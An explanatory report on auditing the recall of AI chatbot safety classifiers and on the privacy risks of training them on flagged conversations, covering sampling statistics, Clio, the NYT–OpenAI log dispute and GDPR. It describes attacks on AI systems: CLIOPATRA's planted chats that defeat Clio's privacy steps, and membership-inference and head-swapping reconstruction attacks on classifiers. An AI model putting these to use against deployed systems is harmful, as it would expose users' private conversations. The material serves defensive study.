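A company can build a random audit sample by picking conversations at random, regardless of their score, and labeling them. Every kind of violation then appears in the sample about as often as in the traffic, including violations in languages or styles that the classifier handles badly. If the company has already reviewed every flagged conversation, it only needs to sample from the 994,205 that were not flagged.

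Suppose it reads 1% of them, or about 9,942. Each of the 200 missed violations has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so reviewers find two on average. They multiply the number they find by 100 to estimate the total. The number they find has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the estimate of 200 misses has a standard error of about 141.

| Violations found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
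|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 100 | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 200 | 80% |
| 3 | 18% | 300 | 73% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 400 or more | 67% or less |

After reading nearly 10,000 conversations, the company still has a 13% chance of concluding that its classifier misses nothing.

A useful estimate requires reading far more conversations. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) aims for an estimate with a 95% chance of being within 20% of the true rate of missed violations. In the example, this would mean reading about 323,000 conversations, nearly a third of the unflagged traffic. A service with 100 times the traffic and the same rates would need to read more conversations, about 475,000, but they would make up less than half a percent of its unflagged traffic.

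OpenAI has a similar difficulty measuring conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. The company therefore also relies on structured tests before deployment.

### Importance weighting

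The company can't simply pool the audit sample with the flagged conversations, because it has read every flag but only one in 100 of the rest. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each labelled conversation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Let *πᵢ* be the chance that conversation *i* gets a label, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if it is violating and 0 if it is harmless. The estimated number of violations is

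Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the labelled conversations. A violation with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the sum if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly one. This works only if every conversation has some chance of selection, which a random audit ensures.

The same weights can correct the training data. Instead of minimising the classifier's total error on the labelled conversations, the developer minimises

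Σ *ℓᵢ* / *πᵢ*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the penalty for the classifier's error on conversation *i*. In the earlier example with two forms of violation, the unfamiliar form made up 20% of all violations but only 5% of those in the flagged data. Reviewers who audit 1% of the unflagged conversations find an average of 1.6 unfamiliar violations and 0.4 familiar ones. Since each of these counts 100 times, the unfamiliar form's average share of the weighted violations returns to 20%.

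Any single audit may be far from this average. Reviewers have a 20% chance of finding no unfamiliar violations, which leaves no examples to weight. If they find only one, the classifier trains on that conversation as if it were 100, and may learn its particular wording instead of what such violations have in common.

### How Stripe sampled blocked payments

Stripe, which processes online payments, used importance weighting to correct its fraud filter. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how a filter retrained on a later year's payments did much worse than its predecessor. He attributes the decline mainly to the training data, though fraudsters also change their methods. The old filter had blocked many of the frauds that the new one needed to learn from. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, warned that models trained only on unblocked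 payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud that had been blocked.

Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers:

| | Payments | Outcomes known | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score below 50, allowed | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
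| Score above 50, normally blocked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each payment above 50 had a one in 20 chance of going through, so the 4,000 observed frauds represent an estimated 80,000. The filter would have caught about 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. When Stripe trained the next filter, it also gave each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20.

Letting fraud through costs money, and a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe would learn little by allowing it. Stripe therefore moved to a sliding scale that let through many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. But if only one in 10,000 top-scoring payments goes through, that payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's estimates covered the previous 90 days, and they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period.

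The calculation also assumes that the sampled events are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking each payment session as a whole. Similarly, chatbot users reword requests after a refusal. An AI company would therefore do better to sample whole conversations than single messages, and may need to group related conversations from the same user.

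A payment has to go through before anyone can learn whether it was fraudulent, but a reviewer can label a blocked conversation by reading it. An AI company therefore doesn't have to answer a dangerous request to find out that it was dangerous.

The two companies also lack labels on opposite sides of the threshold. Stripe learns about much of the fraud it allows, because cardholders dispute the charges, but it can't tell which blocked payments would have been fraudulent. An AI company can review everything it flags, but it usually doesn't learn about the violations it lets through. To get the missing labels, Stripe has to allow some payments it would otherwise block and accept some fraud, while an AI company would have to review conversations it didn't flag, which would reduce its users' privacy.

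### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

A company can find more missed violations with the same amount of reading by sampling more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations are in this upper band. Reviewers read 5,000 of them and 4,942 of the other 974,205, for the same total of 9,942. Each violation found in the upper band then has a weight of 4, and each one found among the rest has a weight of about 197.

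| Sampling method and position of the 200 misses | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal chances, any position | 2 | 141 |
| By score, 180 in the upper band and 20 in the lower | 45 | 67 |
| By score, 40 in the upper band and 160 in the lower | 11 | 177 |

If the score is a good guide, the standard error falls by more than half. In the last row, the 40 familiar misses score just below the threshold, but the 160 unfamiliar ones get low scores. Reviewers find five times as many misses as in the plain audit, so the method may seem to be working, but the estimate is less reliable. They have a 44% chance of finding none of the 160, in which case they would estimate about 40 misses and a recall of 95%, when the true recall is 80%.

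Weighting keeps the estimate correct on average even when the scores are poor, but it can't make up for having read too few low-scoring conversations. Ranking the conversations with a different model may help. Wei and colleagues tested this on online comments, using a simple keyword filter that caught 33% of the toxic ones. They divided the remaining comments into bands using scores from a separately trained language model. With the best choice of bands and sample sizes, they needed about half as many labels as with plain random sampling.

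That saving may not hold when violations are much rarer. About 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, roughly 200 times the share of violations among unflagged conversations in the example. When the researchers made toxic comments rarer, dividing the data into more bands no longer helped.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. The combined method divides the data into groups, gives each group a fixed share of the labels, and samples by score within each group. In a test on breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On images of handwritten digits, it was about nine times as efficient. The combination has no guaranteed advantage if the scores predict the errors badly enough,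 as in the last row of the table.

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has used score-based sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking items can enter the sample. When Pinterest changes the model that produces the scores, staff compare estimates from the old and new versions. The estimates should agree within their margins of error, because the scores affect only which items are sampled and how much each one counts.

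### Reading conversations that nobody suspects

The statistical cure requires reading the conversations of people whom nothing marks as suspect, and nearly all of those conversations are harmless.

A flag, even a mistaken one, gives the company a reason to look at a particular conversation. In a random audit, the company reads conversations to check the classifier, which has nothing to do with the users selected. The audit spreads the intrusion evenly, while reviewing only flagged conversations repeatedly exposes people such as crime novelists, whose harmless chats resemble violations. A random audit may also be the only way to discover that the classifier fails on a whole language. Still, most people would probably be more surprised to learn that a stranger had read their chat because it was picked at random than because it was flagged.

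The company could audit only the conversations of people who agree to it, as OpenAI's 2022 system did by drawing its random stream from customers who had consented. But if people refused at the same rates as in the opt-out example, 90% of rule-breakers and 40% of everyone else, the company would find only 20 misses among about 596,000 conversations, even if it read every one it had permission to read. Scaling up to all the unflagged traffic gives an estimated 33 misses instead of the actual 200, and an estimated recall of 96%.

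Another option is to have a language model read the sample first. Dobi and colleagues use one separate from Pinterest's enforcement models and report that it cuts labelling costs by about 95%. An AI company could afford to have such a model check all 994,205 unflagged conversations, which would remove the sampling error.

The low base rate then causes the same trouble as before. Suppose the second model recognises 90% of the missed violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It marks 180 violations and 994 harmless conversations. If *m* is the share of conversations it marks, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, the true share of violations is

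(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With exact values for *r* and *f*, the formula gives the correct answer of 200 misses. But if the company believes that *f* is 0.1% when it is really 0.09%, the formula gives about 90. Few companies could measure a false positive rate that precisely.

People could instead read the 1,174 conversations that the second model marked. They would find 180 of the 200 misses while reading 994 harmless conversations, whereas the random audit would find two misses and require reading about 9,940 harmless conversations. This would greatly improve both accuracy and privacy, but only if the second model recognises what the first one overlooked. A model trained on the same flags might miss the same 160 unfamiliar violations.

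Some evidence suggests that a second detector can help with gaps in the first one's training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains a small probe to recover violations that safety classifiers miss. On one dataset, the probe's recovery rate for Llama Guard 3's misses was seven percentage points higher for a rule absent from that classifier's training than for rules included in it. Three other comparisons found no clear difference. The probe still needs examples labelled under the company's own policy.

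### What Clio can and can't show

Anthropic's Clio system partly resolves the conflict between auditing and privacy by letting staff study patterns in conversations without reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude first answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. The system converts these short answers into numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters. Claude writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

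Clio has four privacy steps. First, Claude is told to leave private details out of its answers about each conversation. Second, the system discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Third, Claude is told again to leave out private details when it summarises each remaining cluster. Finally, Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

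Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of conversations and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives, and clusters with high ratings but few flags suggested false negatives.

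The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because the personal details made the requests look like attempts to track someone. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules banned. In a cluster of requests for "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged 31% of conversations.

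These results came from conversations chosen without regard to flags, so they could reveal kinds of error that reviewing only flagged conversations would miss. But the comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it couldn't detect violations that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked. The 31% doesn't measure recall, because some conversations in the cluster may not have broken any rule.

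Clio is also better at finding problems than at counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which calls Clio by its new name, Anthropic Insights, warns that the system's descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even in ordinary chats. Anthropic advises against using the clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

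For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio with weaker privacy protection. This version keeps small clusters and skips the final privacy check, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. Even the full set of privacy steps does not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio by adding chats designed to defeat those steps.

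A company could use Clio to find groups of conversations worth reviewing, then use a weighted sample to estimate how many violations they contain. Suppose the 160 unfamiliar misses fall into a cluster of 5,000 conversations. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of these would find about 32 violations, which gives an estimate of 160 with a standard error of about 25. This is much more precise than the plain audit and requires about a tenth of the reading. The company would still need a smaller random audit of the remaining traffic to look for misses that formed no recognisable cluster.

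### Checking the labels and the next classifier

Audits are only as reliable as their labels, and a new classifier can fail in ways that the old one didn't. The table compares several other checks.

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second label | Careless mistakes, unclear rules | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Blind review | Deference to the classifier | Mistakes reviewers make without seeing a flag |
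| Appeals | False positives that users know about | Misses, and flags users never learn of |
| Separate test set | Decline from one version to the next | Kinds of misuse that are missing from the set |
| Silent running beside the old classifier | Differences between the two on current traffic | Violations that both miss |

A second reviewer matters most in random audits, because almost all the conversations in them are harmless. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as violating, they will report about 99 false violations alongside the two real ones. The company would then estimate about 10,100 missed violations and a recall of 7%. If a second reviewer checked all 101 reported violations, with the same error rate and independent mistakes, about one false violation would remain. Meta may have two people label the same item when it measures precision, with a third to settle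 disagreements.

Blind review can show why reviewers confirm false flags. The company could show some reviewers a set of flagged novelists' chats with the flags visible, and show others the same chats unmarked and mixed with unflagged ones. If the first group wrongly labels 90% of the flagged chats as violations and the second wrongly labels 50%, deference to the flags explains 40 percentage points of the error. The remaining errors need a different remedy, such as clearer rules. The unflagged chats could come from the random audit, so nobody would have to read more private conversations for the experiment.

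Appeals give the company labels it doesn't have to look for, from people with a strong reason to point out mistakes. If an appeal succeeds, the conversation can become a training example labelled harmless. But appeals aren't a random sample, because some people are much more willing to complain than others. The company can't correct for this with importance weights unless it knows each person's chance of appealing. A rejected appeal is also weak evidence that the flag was right if the second reviewer has seen the first one's verdict.

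Appeals don't reveal missed violations, because users appeal only when they are flagged. Customer reports can cover both missed violations and false flags. Stripe lets businesses report fraud that its risk score missed and legitimate payments that it wrongly treated as risky, and uses the reports to improve its models. But reports are a poor measure of how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the prevalence they measured by sampling.

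A test set can show whether successive classifiers are getting worse, provided that its examples and labels don't come from the classifiers' own flags and the company keeps it out of the training data. Stripe can use its weighted payments to test any number of new filters, including ones with different thresholds. Rare violations require a large test set. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a test with 100 known violations can measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. At the example's base rate, a random test set would need about 100,000 conversations to contain that many violations.

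Developers can make a smaller test set useful by adding known violations, but the set then measures recall only for the kinds of violation they thought to include. Any fixed set also becomes outdated as users change, so Pinterest renews the expert-labelled examples it uses to check its labelling model and has people check a random subset of each day's sample.

Running a new classifier silently beside the old one tests it on current traffic and requires much less reading than an audit. The new classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of the violations of each form, whether or not the old one flagged them. Reviewers read only the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree, and find 180 violations that only the new one flagged and 80 that only the old one flagged, so the new classifier catches 100 more. This comparison is fairer than one that uses a test set made from the old flags.

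The comparison measures the improvement but not recall, because both classifiers miss the same 20 violations. Finding those requires a random audit or a detector that makes different mistakes. A silent trial also can't reveal feedback loops, so the company has to keep auditing after the switch.

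## How can training on flagged conversations expose the people in them?

Training a classifier on flagged conversations can expose the people in them in three ways. A company has to store the conversations, someone has to label them, and the finished classifier may retain traces of the text.

### Stored conversations

Storing the text exposes people most directly, because anyone who gets into the database can read all of it. A company may keep flagged chats for enforcement even if it never trains on them, but a training set is usually an extra copy, often in another system that different staff can open. It also labels each conversation as a violation or harmless. In the example of a million conversations, someone who stole the training set would get 5,795 flagged chats, 800 labeled as violations and 4,995 as harmless.

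Conversations can be very personal. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of what people bring to ChatGPT, including intimate letters to a partner, questions about immigration status and personal finances. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that logs often exceed 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords.

Leaks can happen without an attacker. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Employees can also misuse the access they need for their work, and encryption doesn't stop someone who is authorised to read the text. Even if a company's security is perfect, a court can order it to hand over conversations.

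### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether the chatbot had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

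The two sides also fought over how many conversations the publishers' lawyers could examine.

| Date | Step in the case | Conversations or logs |
|---|---|---:|
| May 2025 | Publishers propose a sample | More than 1.4 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Publishers ask the court for a smaller sample | 120 million |
| November 2025 | Court orders OpenAI to hand over the agreed sample | 20 million |
| March 2026 | Court orders OpenAI to produce further logs | 88 million |

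OpenAI wanted to search the 20 million conversations first and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to qualify, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, reasoning that the other conversations could also bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. According to the National Law Review, she relied on three privacy safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting how the lawyers could use the material.

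District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied after masking personal information and setting up controls against copying or printing irrelevant chats.

The order for 88 million more logs followed in March. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles.

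In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. They accused it of deleting billions of relevant conversations or making them unsearchable (L'Orient Today, *New York Times led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*). They also alleged that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million de-identified conversations before the Times sued (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). An OpenAI spokesperson called the publishers' allegations "blatantly false" (Associated Press, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

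The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise customers' chats. Users who deleted a chat in time therefore kept it out of the sample. Although the publishers didn't select conversations by whether OpenAI had flagged them, the case matters for flagged chats because a court can still demand one that a company retains after the user deletes it.

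Courts sometimes limit which stored conversations a company must hand over. OpenAI's filing cites a case against Noom, a weight-loss service, in which the plaintiffs wanted the coaching chats of 2,500 users, including those who had not complained. The judge ordered a search for relevant chats instead. But in a copyright case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to hand over a sample of five million prompts and replies, so a company can't promise users that only its own staff will read a stored conversation.

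### The people who read the chats

Human review can harm privacy even if nothing leaks. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not expect a stranger to read them, and the harm doesn't depend on the stranger knowing their name. OpenAI made a similar argument against the publishers, citing a 2006 ruling involving Google in which a court found that text can raise privacy issues even without identifying details. The argument also applies to OpenAI's own reviewers, although they have a stronger reason to read a flagged chat than lawyers have to read a random one.

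Human review of voice assistant recordings has already exposed private conversations. In 2019, a contractor who checked recordings from Apple's Siri told The Guardian that workers regularly heard medical discussions, drug deals and couples having sex. Many of the recordings came from accidental activations, when people had not meant to speak to Siri. Apple apologised and suspended the programme. A false positive in a safety classifier is similar, because it can also send a private conversation to a human reviewer by mistake.

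In the example, about six in seven of the flagged conversations reviewers read are harmless. Having a second person label each conversation would improve accuracy but double the number of readings from 5,795 to 11,590. A company also needs reviewers who understand languages and dialects with few speakers, but a reviewer from a small community is more likely to recognise the person who wrote the chat.

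### Can a classifier reveal who was in its training set?

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It is possible because models usually fit the examples they trained on slightly better than new ones. The simplest attack measures the classifier's loss on a text,

*L* = −log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If *p* is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and if *p* is 0.80, it is about 0.22. The attacker guesses that texts with a loss below some threshold were in the training data.

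A low loss may only mean that the text is easy to classify. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target classifier resembles more.

Researchers test these attacks by training a model on some texts, holding back others from the same source, and measuring how well the attack tells the two groups apart. The groups must be similar, because if all the training texts were flagged chats and all the held-back texts were ordinary ones, an attack could succeed by detecting suspicious topics rather than the model's memory of its training data.

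The gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training text and on new text gives a rough idea of how well the simplest attack could identify which texts were used in training. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) trained a small language model to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. It was right on 63.8% of the training reviews and 58.3% of new ones. An attacker who guessed that correctly classified reviews came from the training set and the rest did not would be right about 52.8% of the time on an equal mix of training and new reviews, compared with 50% for random guessing. For a second classifier, which assigned Reddit comments to forums, the figure would be about 53.7%.

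Better attacks can reveal more, but they are still far from reliable on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used reference models to attack language models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random training text above a random new one. These models learned from huge collections of web text, but a safety classifier that makes several passes over a few thousand conversations may memorise more of each one.

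Averages can also hide a serious risk to a few people, because an attack may fail on most texts but identify some unusual ones as training data with high confidence. Researchers therefore often report how many training texts an attack finds while mislabeling very few other texts as training data.

Even with a very low false positive rate, an attacker trying to identify training conversations can be wrong most of the time if few of the conversations tested were in the training set. Suppose a company trains on all 5,795 flagged conversations out of a million, and an attacker tests the full million. If the attacker correctly marks 10% of the training conversations and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, that is about 580 conversations that were in the training set and 994 that weren't, so only 37% of the marks are correct. If the company instead trained on half of the flagged conversations and the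 attacker tested only flagged ones, the same rates would make about 99% of the marks correct.

A chat's presence in this training set is sensitive because it suggests that the classifier flagged the chat, perhaps for self-harm or a crime. If an employer has a copy of a worker's chat, learning that it is in the set would suggest that the worker really sent it to the chatbot and that the chatbot's company found it suspicious. The employer might treat that as proof of wrongdoing, although only 14% of the flagged conversations in the example break the rules.

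Adding randomly chosen conversations to the training set makes membership in it weaker evidence that a conversation was flagged. If the company also trained on the audit sample of 9,942 unflagged conversations, only 37% of the training set would be flagged conversations. This protects a chat about poison less than one about holiday plans, because an attacker can guess from the text which one was flagged.

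### Can an attacker recover the text?

Reconstruction is a stronger attack than membership inference because it recovers words that the attacker doesn't already have. Language models that write text are the easier target. An attacker can give such a model the start of a training text and let it complete the rest, which might be a credit card number. The attacker can also sample a large amount of text and look for passages copied from the training data. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, warn that powerful generative models can and do memorise details from their training data.

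A classifier that outputs one score is harder to attack than a model that generates text. It is trained to predict a label, not the next word of a user's message. An attacker can't ask it to continue a sentence and has to supply complete guesses. If the service reveals only whether it blocked a request, each guess gives the attacker at most one yes-or-no answer.

Elmahdy and Salem showed how to get around part of this limitation. Many text classifiers start as general language models whose final layer, or "head", predicts words. Developers replace it with a head that predicts labels and then train the model on their own examples. The attack assumes that the attacker has the finished classifier's weights, meaning the numbers it learned in training, and knows all but one word of a training text. It has two stages:

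1. The attacker puts the original word-predicting head back on the classifier, which then proposes words for the gap.
2. The attacker restores the label-predicting head, tries each proposed word in the gap and ranks the words by the classifier's loss. The word with the lowest loss is the best guess.

Elmahdy and Salem planted 14 test sentences in the training data, including "My social security number is 1974," and tried to recover the last word of each. An earlier attack had tried all 22,413 words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. Theirs needed as few as about 450 candidates, one-fiftieth as many, but the attacker still had to pick the right word from the list.

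For grammatical sentences, such as one about buying "paranormal UFO towels", the original language model needed fewer candidates than the trained classifier to find the missing word. Its general knowledge of English was therefore more useful than whatever the classifier had memorised. The trained classifier needed fewer candidates for random strings of words, where knowledge of English helps less. This result is better evidence of memorisation, and it is a concern for passwords and ID numbers, which are also hard to guess from context. But recovering one missing word exposes far less than recovering a private conversation would.

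An attacker who knows more can recover more. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) describes an attack that works on ordinary image classifiers and doesn't need a generative model. It assumes the attacker knows every training example except one. That assumption is useful for finding the worst case, but few real attackers would have all but one of the conversations in a company's training set.

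### Which classifiers leak most?

How much a classifier can leak depends on its size, what it outputs and who has its weights. A linear probe has relatively few parameters, so it can memorise little of the conversations it was trained on. A large language model can memorise much more, but if it outputs only a score, an outsider has few ways to find out what it has memorised.

A classifier that explains its verdicts is riskier. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained a chatbot to explain why messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation service were harmful. If the explanations in such a training set quote or paraphrase users' messages, the model is trained to write details from those messages and might repeat them when explaining its verdict on someone else's similar message. A developer can reduce this risk by training on explanations that refer only to the rule, or by hiding the classifier's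 explanations from users.

Publishing the weights increases the risk for every kind of classifier. Attackers can calculate exact losses as often as they like, without a company limiting their queries or noticing a pattern. They can also replace the classifier's head, as Elmahdy and Salem did. The company can't withdraw downloaded copies, even if someone later discovers a better attack. If a company plans to release a classifier, it would be safer to train the public version without users' conversations.

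### Do the usual defences work?

Masking names helps, but the rest of a conversation can still identify the person who wrote it. In 2006, AOL released search queries from 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Ponomareva and colleagues call de-identification "increasingly inadequate", partly because attackers can link a dataset to outside information. For example, if a user mentions being the only midwife on a small island, the chat can identify her without containing her name or address.

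Heavier masking removes more clues to people's identities but can ruin the data. In January 2026, Judge Wang called OpenAI's redaction of the 20 million chats "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The same tradeoff applies to training data for safety classifiers. Replacing a name with "[PERSON]" usually leaves a threat recognisable, but removing the victim's address and daily routine could make stalking look like an ordinary complaint about a former partner.

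**Removing duplicates** helps because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. It doesn't protect unusual text that appears only once. It can also miss near-copies, such as a request that one user reworded after each refusal. A rare detail from a real chat may also appear in many training examples if a developer uses that chat to generate them.

Importance weighting can increase the risk that a classifier memorises someone's chat. If a company audits 1% of its unflagged conversations, each violation it finds counts 100 times in training, which has a similar effect on memorisation to including 100 copies of that person's chat. Capping the weights would reduce this risk but bring back some of the bias they were meant to correct.

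Restricting access to flagged conversations protects the people in them from outsiders and curious employees. A company can keep the text on a system that blocks copying, record who opens each conversation and show reviewers only the passage they need. But reviewers sometimes need the surrounding conversation to judge that passage correctly, and a court can override the restrictions.

**Deleting a conversation on request** removes it from storage but doesn't undo its effect on a classifier that has already trained on it. Each training example slightly changes the model's weights, and those changes affect how the model responds to every later example. The finished weights contain no separate entry for one person's chat that the company could erase. The chat may also have been used to produce synthetic examples or labels for other models.

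The surest remedy is to retrain without the conversation. This is expensive for a large chatbot but much more practical for a classifier that the company updates regularly anyway. The company could leave deleted conversations out of the next version's training data, but it would have to start from a model that never trained on them. Starting from the old classifier's weights would carry over their influence, and using the old classifier to label the new training data might too.

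### What can unlearning do?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove a training example's influence without full retraining. One exact method divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' scores. When a user asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that used their chat, this time without it. This takes less computation than retraining everything, but each model learns from less data, which could make rare violations harder to recognise.

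Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for instance by training it to behave as if the conversation had never been in its training data. They take less computation, but their success is hard to verify. A company can run a membership inference attack before and after the change, but even if the attack stops working, a stronger one might succeed. The adjustment may hide a memorised passage without removing it. It could also make the classifier worse at catching similar violations.

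Unlearning can also leak information, because someone with both the old and new versions of a classifier could compare their scores on the same conversation. An unusually large change might suggest that a person had asked the company to remove that conversation. Replacing many conversations in one update would make such comparisons less informative.

### Is the greater risk in the text or the model?

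For a private classifier that outputs only a score, most of the risk comes from storing and reading the conversations. A thief, an employee or an opposing lawyer with access to the training set can read thousands of them in full, and may be able to link them to accounts. Someone attacking the classifier usually needs most of a conversation's text already, and may learn only that it was probably in the training set.

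Some of the storage risk would exist without training, because companies also need flagged chats for investigations and appeals. Training adds to that risk if the company makes more copies, keeps them longer or shows them to more people. Deleting the training copies promptly and limiting who labels them would therefore protect users more than making a classifier that outputs only a score slightly harder to attack.

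The classifier itself becomes more of a privacy risk if the company publishes its weights or trains it to write explanations. It can then reach far more people than the stored conversations would, and it may still exist after the company has deleted them all. Deleting the conversations reduces the larger risk, which comes from the stored text, but doesn't remove anything the model has memorised. The company would therefore also need to limit memorisation during training, for example with differential privacy.

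## What does the law allow?

The main European and US privacy statutes have no specific rule for training safety classifiers on flagged chats, so companies have to apply general rules. European law requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and its regulators mostly act against companies that mislead people or treat them unfairly.

### Finding a legal ground in Europe

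The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes a flagged chat linked to an account, and a chat without a name if its details still identify someone. The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using such data, but only consent and legitimate interest are realistic for training.

Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and they can withdraw it at any time. A company that trains on flagged chats after a user has opted out can't rely on that user's consent, so it would normally need a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't override. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained how to apply this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion isn't law and courts can disagree with it, but the EDPB expects national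 authorities to take "utmost account" of it.

The first of the test's three parts requires the company to have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real, which should be easy to show for a safety classifier. The EDPB gives detecting fraudulent content or behaviour as an example of such an interest. "AI safety research", one of the purposes in Anthropic's policy, is vaguer, and an authority might ask what research the company means.

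Training on users' chats must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well. The evidence is mixed. Real chats clearly improved OpenAI's 2022 classifier, but Anthropic may not have needed them to update its biology classifier. Whether they are necessary probably depends on the type of harm, and a company could support its case by training one classifier with users' chats and one without, and comparing the results. The amount of data matters too. In the example of a million conversations, an authority might accept training on the 800 violations but ask why the company needs all 4,995 harmless chats.

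Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the effects on the people whose data it uses. The EDPB considers how private the data are, how many people are affected, whether any are children, and whether those people benefit. It also gives great weight to what users can reasonably expect, and warns that a line in a privacy policy doesn't settle this. That makes Anthropic's exception for flagged chats harder to justify, since some of Anthropic's summaries leave it out. Someone who asks for working malware might expect the company to study the request, but a novelist asking about poison probably wouldn't.

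A company can improve its legal position with safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. Anthropic doesn't offer that opt-out for flagged chats. This doesn't make the training unlawful, but Anthropic has to rely more on the other safeguards.

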